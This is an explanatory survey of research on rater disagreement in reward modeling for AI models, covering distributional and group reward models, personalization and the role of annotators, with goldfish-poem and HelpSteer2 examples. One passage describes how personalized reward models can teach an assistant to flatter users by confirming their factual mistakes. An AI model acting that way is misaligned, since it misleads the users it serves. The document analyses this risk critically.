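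Zhang and colleagues then measured how often each model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, a measure called AUROC. Single-score models scored slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The bell-curve model reached 0.615 on MultiPref, and a related model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both results are about 0.16 above the best single-score model on the same data. The bell-curve model still predicted raters' choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model did.

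A developer could use such a model to set divisive pairs aside, but it would misclassify many pairs. If the model's divisiveness ratings follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of pair, a threshold that catches half of the diverging pairs in MultiPref also flags about a third of the agreed ones. The spread also doesn't show why raters differ, since it would be the same for all three hypothetical pools, including the one whose raters choose at random.

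If a dataset records only choices, even the size of the spread is uncertain. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes no predicted choice. (Zhang and colleagues avoid this because their cut-offs for ties and strong preferences fix the scale.) Fang and colleagues solve this with two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it passes a low bar and one for a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2, and 84% of people think a poem passes the low bar while 16% think it passes the high one, its average and spread are both 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 1, but the spread is about 4.

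With these extra labels, a small model trained on MultiPref scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model and 73% for a bell-curve model without them. The gain may have little to do with disagreement, because the extra labels contain no information about how people differ. They came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, which gave each response one score, so the new model may have just learned to imitate a stronger one. On PPE-P, a benchmark of people's votes between chatbots, at least two of the three versions with extra labels did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry after training on MultiPref. Asking several people whether each response is bad, acceptable or excellent would be a better test of the idea.

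Fang and colleagues also tried subtracting part of the spread from the average when choosing among responses, and another reward model scored the chosen responses higher. Subtracting the spread makes sense when it comes from uncertainty about quality, but if it comes from differences in taste, the developer is penalizing poems because people disagree about them.

### One score per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives each group its own reward model and trains the assistant to maximize the worst-off group's average reward. It infers the groups with a mixture model, so they don't have to be known in advance. In one test with two groups, GPT-4 judged the trained assistant better than the original model in 57.8% of comparisons by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. Zhang and colleagues point out that work of this kind has relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies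 the researchers chose.

Protecting the worst-off group can make the outcome much worse for everyone else. Take the earlier case in which sixty raters would give poem A 10 out of 10 and poem B only 1, while the other forty would give A 0 and B 2. An assistant that has to pick one poem under this rule picks B, because B's lowest group rating is 1 and A's is 0. Choosing B over A raises the forty raters' score by only 2 points and lowers the average rating from 6 to 1.4.

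The rule also compares scores between groups, although preference labels give no basis for doing so. Adding 5 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores leaves every predicted choice the same, but it can change which group counts as worst off. A developer therefore needs a common starting point, such as measuring each group's scores relative to its score for the original assistant. Even then, a one-point difference may not mean the same in every group.

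*MoPLEx* (2026) infers groups from rankings of several responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. In this model, a rater picks each response as the favorite with a chance proportional to exp(score), then chooses among the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. With several groups, the chance of a ranking is the weighted average of its chances under each group's scores, and training fits the scores and weights to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. Two groups are enough to reproduce the three-poem example, where sixty raters rank the poems A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A.

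The groups share one language model, and each has a small add-on, which saves computation. *MoPLEx* reports that clustering accuracy improved by 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% over a single ranking model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Some of the data contained several evaluation criteria, so the "groups" the method recovers aren't always groups of people and might instead reflect criteria such as helpfulness or brevity.

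### A set of models that matches the vote

A developer can also reproduce the split without assigning raters to groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score A higher should match the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer goldfish poem A, models with 60% of the weight should score it higher. Training reduces the average squared difference between that weight and the share of people. A single model that always scores A higher would have an error of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, on this pair.

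The program trains the first model on the vote shares, trains each later model on the remaining error, and readjusts the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error on new prompts than any single model that always picks one side could achieve. The gains leveled off at around six models.

The comparison is a little generous, because a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split exactly. But strong training on its scores can produce an assistant that nearly always writes the same kind of poem, while a set of reward models can produce several assistants that each write a different kind.

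These assistants may not match any real rater's preferences. Suppose half the raters like long, rhymed poems and half like short, unrhymed ones, but each pair in the dataset differs only in length or only in rhyme. The raters then split 50–50 on every pair. A model that scores long, unrhymed poems highest and another that scores short, rhymed ones highest would together match all the votes, though no rater has either taste. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the true groups from anonymous votes and aim only to match the vote shares.

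### Scores for individual users

Few people supply enough labels to train a reward model on their labels alone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore fits a few basic scoring functions to everyone's labels and gives each rater a personal set of weights for combining them. Training chooses the functions and weights that make the raters' choices most probable.

Suppose one reward function scores rhyme and gives poem A 2 points and poem B none, while another scores humor and gives B 3 points and A none. A rater with weights of 0.8 on rhyme and 0.2 on humor scores A at 1.6 and B at 0.6, and chooses A 73% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 0.8 and 1.8, and the rater chooses A 27% of the time. A new user needs to provide only enough labels to estimate their weights. In the full proposal, the personalized models then become candidates for a jury that decides on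 the assistant's behavior.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a general reward model to adapt to a new user from a few examples. Its datasets show how hard it is to find many people with plenty of data each. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 users, with about six conversations each. A dataset of Reddit summaries has around 3,750 labeled pairs per person, but only 40 people.

Current models are moderately good at predicting personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained small reward models to predict people's ratings of personalized answers and got a correlation of only about 0.3. That was roughly as good as the stronger AI judges it tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models may do better, but some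 of the difficulty is in the ratings, since even trained annotators agreed only moderately about whether an answer suited somebody else. These ratings also don't include the opinion of the user, who is best placed to judge.

### How raters and labels changed the assistant

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters changes a finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The ratings covered toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on different selections of the ratings, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

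Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences.

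These results don't show that one group's ratings produce a better assistant. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the groups seem to have used different standards. GPT-4o-mini may have applied a standard closer to the White participants'. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but another panel of experts might have judged differently. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

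The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference than the raters' gender.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each response | 22.9 |
| Majority rating | 15.8 |
| First rater's rating only | 14.6 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that suppressing it weakens training. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly mostly because there were so few of them, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses and only about 260 were left. Their conclusion also doesn't explain why average ratings worked about as well as keeping every rating, since averaging erases disagreement as thoroughly as a majority vote does. Averaging may have worked because it uses every rater's judgment, which reduces random error. The results show that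 discarding ratings is wasteful, but not that the model has learned to represent different views.

### The costs of keeping differences

Small groups supply few labels, so their scores are hard to estimate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to solve this by learning features of good responses from all groups together. When the minority's share fell from 20% to 1% in a test with film reviews, its satisfaction score dropped by 12.3% under MaxMin-RLHF and by 5.5% with shared features. On math problems, the shared method gave the minority a higher average score in only three of five settings. Sharing features should help most when the minority values the same things as other groups but weights them differently. If it cares about something no other group notices, other groups' labels are a poor substitute for its own.

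Developers could fill the gaps with artificial labels. Xu, Derricks and colleagues asked a language model to rate texts as a person with certain demographic traits would. The model's ratings matched people's moderately well, and the best way to mix the two varied between datasets. This approach risks stereotyping people. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. Even if the group averages were accurate, choosing poems by a user's age would be a mistake, because many people differ from their group's average.

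Personal scores can reward flattery. A user who believes that goldfish forget everything after three seconds may prefer answers that say so. A reward model trained on that user's choices can treat that preference as a matter of taste, like a preference for short answers, and the assistant then learns to confirm the mistake. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of models small, partly to avoid creating echo chambers. A developer could also personalize only length, tone and format, and use one shared standard for accuracy.

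The assistant usually has to give one answer, whatever the reward model stores. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of assistants. The developer can show the user several answers or combine them into one, choose the assistant that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick an assistant at random according to the weights. Random choice suits goldfish poems, because users as a whole then see both kinds, but it would be reckless for drug doses. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the public's split, though they warn that a neutral answer can have a hidden slant.

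Xu and colleagues compare the problem to that of a court, which must issue one ruling but can publish dissenting opinions. An assistant can likewise recommend one course of action and explain why some people would choose another. Current evaluations may discourage other reasonable approaches, such as asking for clarification. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge scored answers to ambiguous prompts at 8.48 out of 10 on average when they covered several interpretations, and at 6.94 when they asked what the user meant.

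### What raters are there to do

These designs can preserve group differences, but a developer still has to decide whether a difference is worth preserving. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the raters' role. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they help the designers learn facts about the world or about what people think. In the authority model, they make the decision themselves because they represent the public.

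| Job | Whom to recruit | Whether agreement is a good sign | What to do with a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, especially with the designers | Usually treat it as noise and keep one label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Usually keep one label |
| Evidence about people's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Not necessarily | Keep the shares |
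| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not necessarily | Use a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Designers may overrule raters who are applying the designers' judgment for them. When raters provide evidence, designers have reason to listen unless they know better. When raters have authority, designers have a reason to follow their ratings even if they disagree. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has such authority. It requires a representative group and a company that has agreed to accept the group's decisions.

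Many instructions leave the rater's task unclear. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters could have thought they were being asked about company policy, the community's standards or their own opinion. A reward model with two groups might then separate raters by how they understood the task rather than by their tastes.

### A split over length

For the question about gold and silver necklaces, say 60 of 100 raters choose the short answer and 40 choose the long one.

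If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can settle the disagreement by deciding how long such answers should be. If they want short answers, the 40 labels are mistakes, and it is more useful to clarify the instructions than to train a reward model with two groups, which would preserve the misunderstanding.

If the raters' choices are meant to show what users want, the 60–40 split is itself the finding, and a majority vote would discard much of it. The developer should check that the raters resemble the users, then check whether each rater chooses consistently. If the same people keep choosing long answers, scoring answers separately for each user or adding a length setting could satisfy both groups. If their choices change from day to day, there is no stable preference to personalize for.

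The raters could also have authority over the default length, and a majority vote would then make it short. Coyne sees no moral need for this, because companies have a legitimate interest in the style of their products' responses. Coyne recommends extension for style, perhaps combined with evidence about customers. That seems right for a default, but the company's interest in style is a weaker reason to ignore an individual who keeps asking for more detail, since the company loses little by agreeing.

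### A split over a factual error

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose powers produce the whole group. One response recommends Pollard's rho and the other recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, although Pollard's rho can help with one step, factoring. Suppose 60 raters choose the sieve response because it is easier to read, and 40 choose the Pollard's rho response.

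Designers who want raters to extend their judgment could overrule the 60, but this helps only if the designers know number theory. If they believe in the sieve too, raters who do their job will spread the error. Coyne notes that designers who only want the truth should choose raters for their knowledge rather than for their similarity to the designers.

This treats the raters' judgments as evidence about a fact, as Coyne recommends for factual accuracy. Three mathematicians would provide better evidence than the original hundred raters. The developer shouldn't store the 60–40 split as a difference in taste, and adding more raters with the same misconception wouldn't help. The form should also let raters mark both answers as wrong, because even a unanimous preference for Pollard's rho wouldn't make it correct.

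The sieve doesn't find a generator, and no vote can change that mathematical fact. A representative group could reasonably decide other questions, such as whether an assistant that isn't sure should answer or admit that it isn't sure.

### A split over a refusal

In another prompt that divided raters, a user asks what concepts to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. The assistant refuses in one response and starts to help in the other. Suppose 60 raters want the assistant to help and 40 want it to refuse.

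Under extension, the raters apply the company's safety policy. If the policy allows fiction, the 40 are wrong, and if it forbids the subject, the 60 are wrong. Either way, the company keeps one label and is clearly responsible for the result, which Coyne counts as an advantage.

Treated as evidence, the labels could answer two questions. The first is whether the response would help somebody plan real violence. People who know about political violence can judge this better than most, and one who spots a usable plan may matter more than 99 who don't. Coyne adds that people in a threatened group may notice dangers that outsiders miss, so the developer needs a wide range of raters rather than a proportional sample. The second question is how many people find such a game unacceptable. A representative sample can answer that, and the developer should keep the 60–40 split because it measures how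 opinion is divided.

Under authority, a representative group decides what the assistant should do, and a 60–40 vote in favor of helping settles the question. The company can't remove raters who disagree with its own policy. If it does and then says the public decided, it shifts the blame for its own choice, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

Coyne recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks the public should have a say in whether the assistant gives it. This case is harder than the video game because a majority could vote to keep users from learning something true. Coyne allows that a group's discretion may have limits, and a requirement to be accurate is a good one.

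When raters disagree about dangerous requests, personalized scores are a poor solution, because the people who most want a harmful answer would be the most likely to get it. But the video game is probably harmless, and a setting that allows political fiction for adults could respect both sides.

### Who decides which job applies

One prompt can raise questions of length, accuracy and safety together, so Coyne recommends labeling each quality separately, with different raters and rules where necessary. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, should be made by the designers, from evidence or by a representative group. Somebody must still choose among these options, and in practice it will be the company, unless a law or an agreement gives the choice to others.

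### When a stable reading is wrong

A group can share a reading, apply it consistently and still be wrong. A reward model with group scores could accurately learn that more conservative raters tend to mark African American English as toxic, and an assistant trained with that model might treat ordinary speech as offensive. The pattern is useful to people who study how language is judged, but it would be a bad standard for moderating a forum because it would harm people for the way they talk.

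How common a view is doesn't settle whether a reward model should keep it. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models from a set, meaning those that disagree most often with the population, without losing much accuracy in matching the votes. This would remove a model of someone who hates all poetry, but also a model of a small group that correctly objects to a common prejudice, while the prejudice itself would stay. Chua and colleagues make the related point that a response that loses a vote may be bad or may be valid under another reading, and a single score doesn't show which. The developer has to examine the reasons for a label and the likely effects of acting on it.

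Xu and colleagues argue that preserving disagreement is valuable in itself because disagreement reflects the variety of human values. Their argument doesn't settle how to handle a sincere reading that hurts other people. A developer can keep labels that reflect such a reading in the dataset, where others can examine them, without training the assistant to satisfy them.

The opposite danger is that a developer discards people's real views while trying to remove noise. Removing the less consistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues identified made the harm ratings stricter. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency. This suggests that the filter wouldn't remove one demographic group wholesale, though Ghafouri and colleagues can't rule out small effects. The people removed could still share a view that no questionnaire recorded.

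Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers from people with no opinion, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models. A cautious developer could start by filtering out individual labels rather than people, since someone whose ratings of a greeting vary wildly may still have firm views about medical advice. Before removing anyone entirely, the developer can train the reward model with and without that person's labels and see which answers change.
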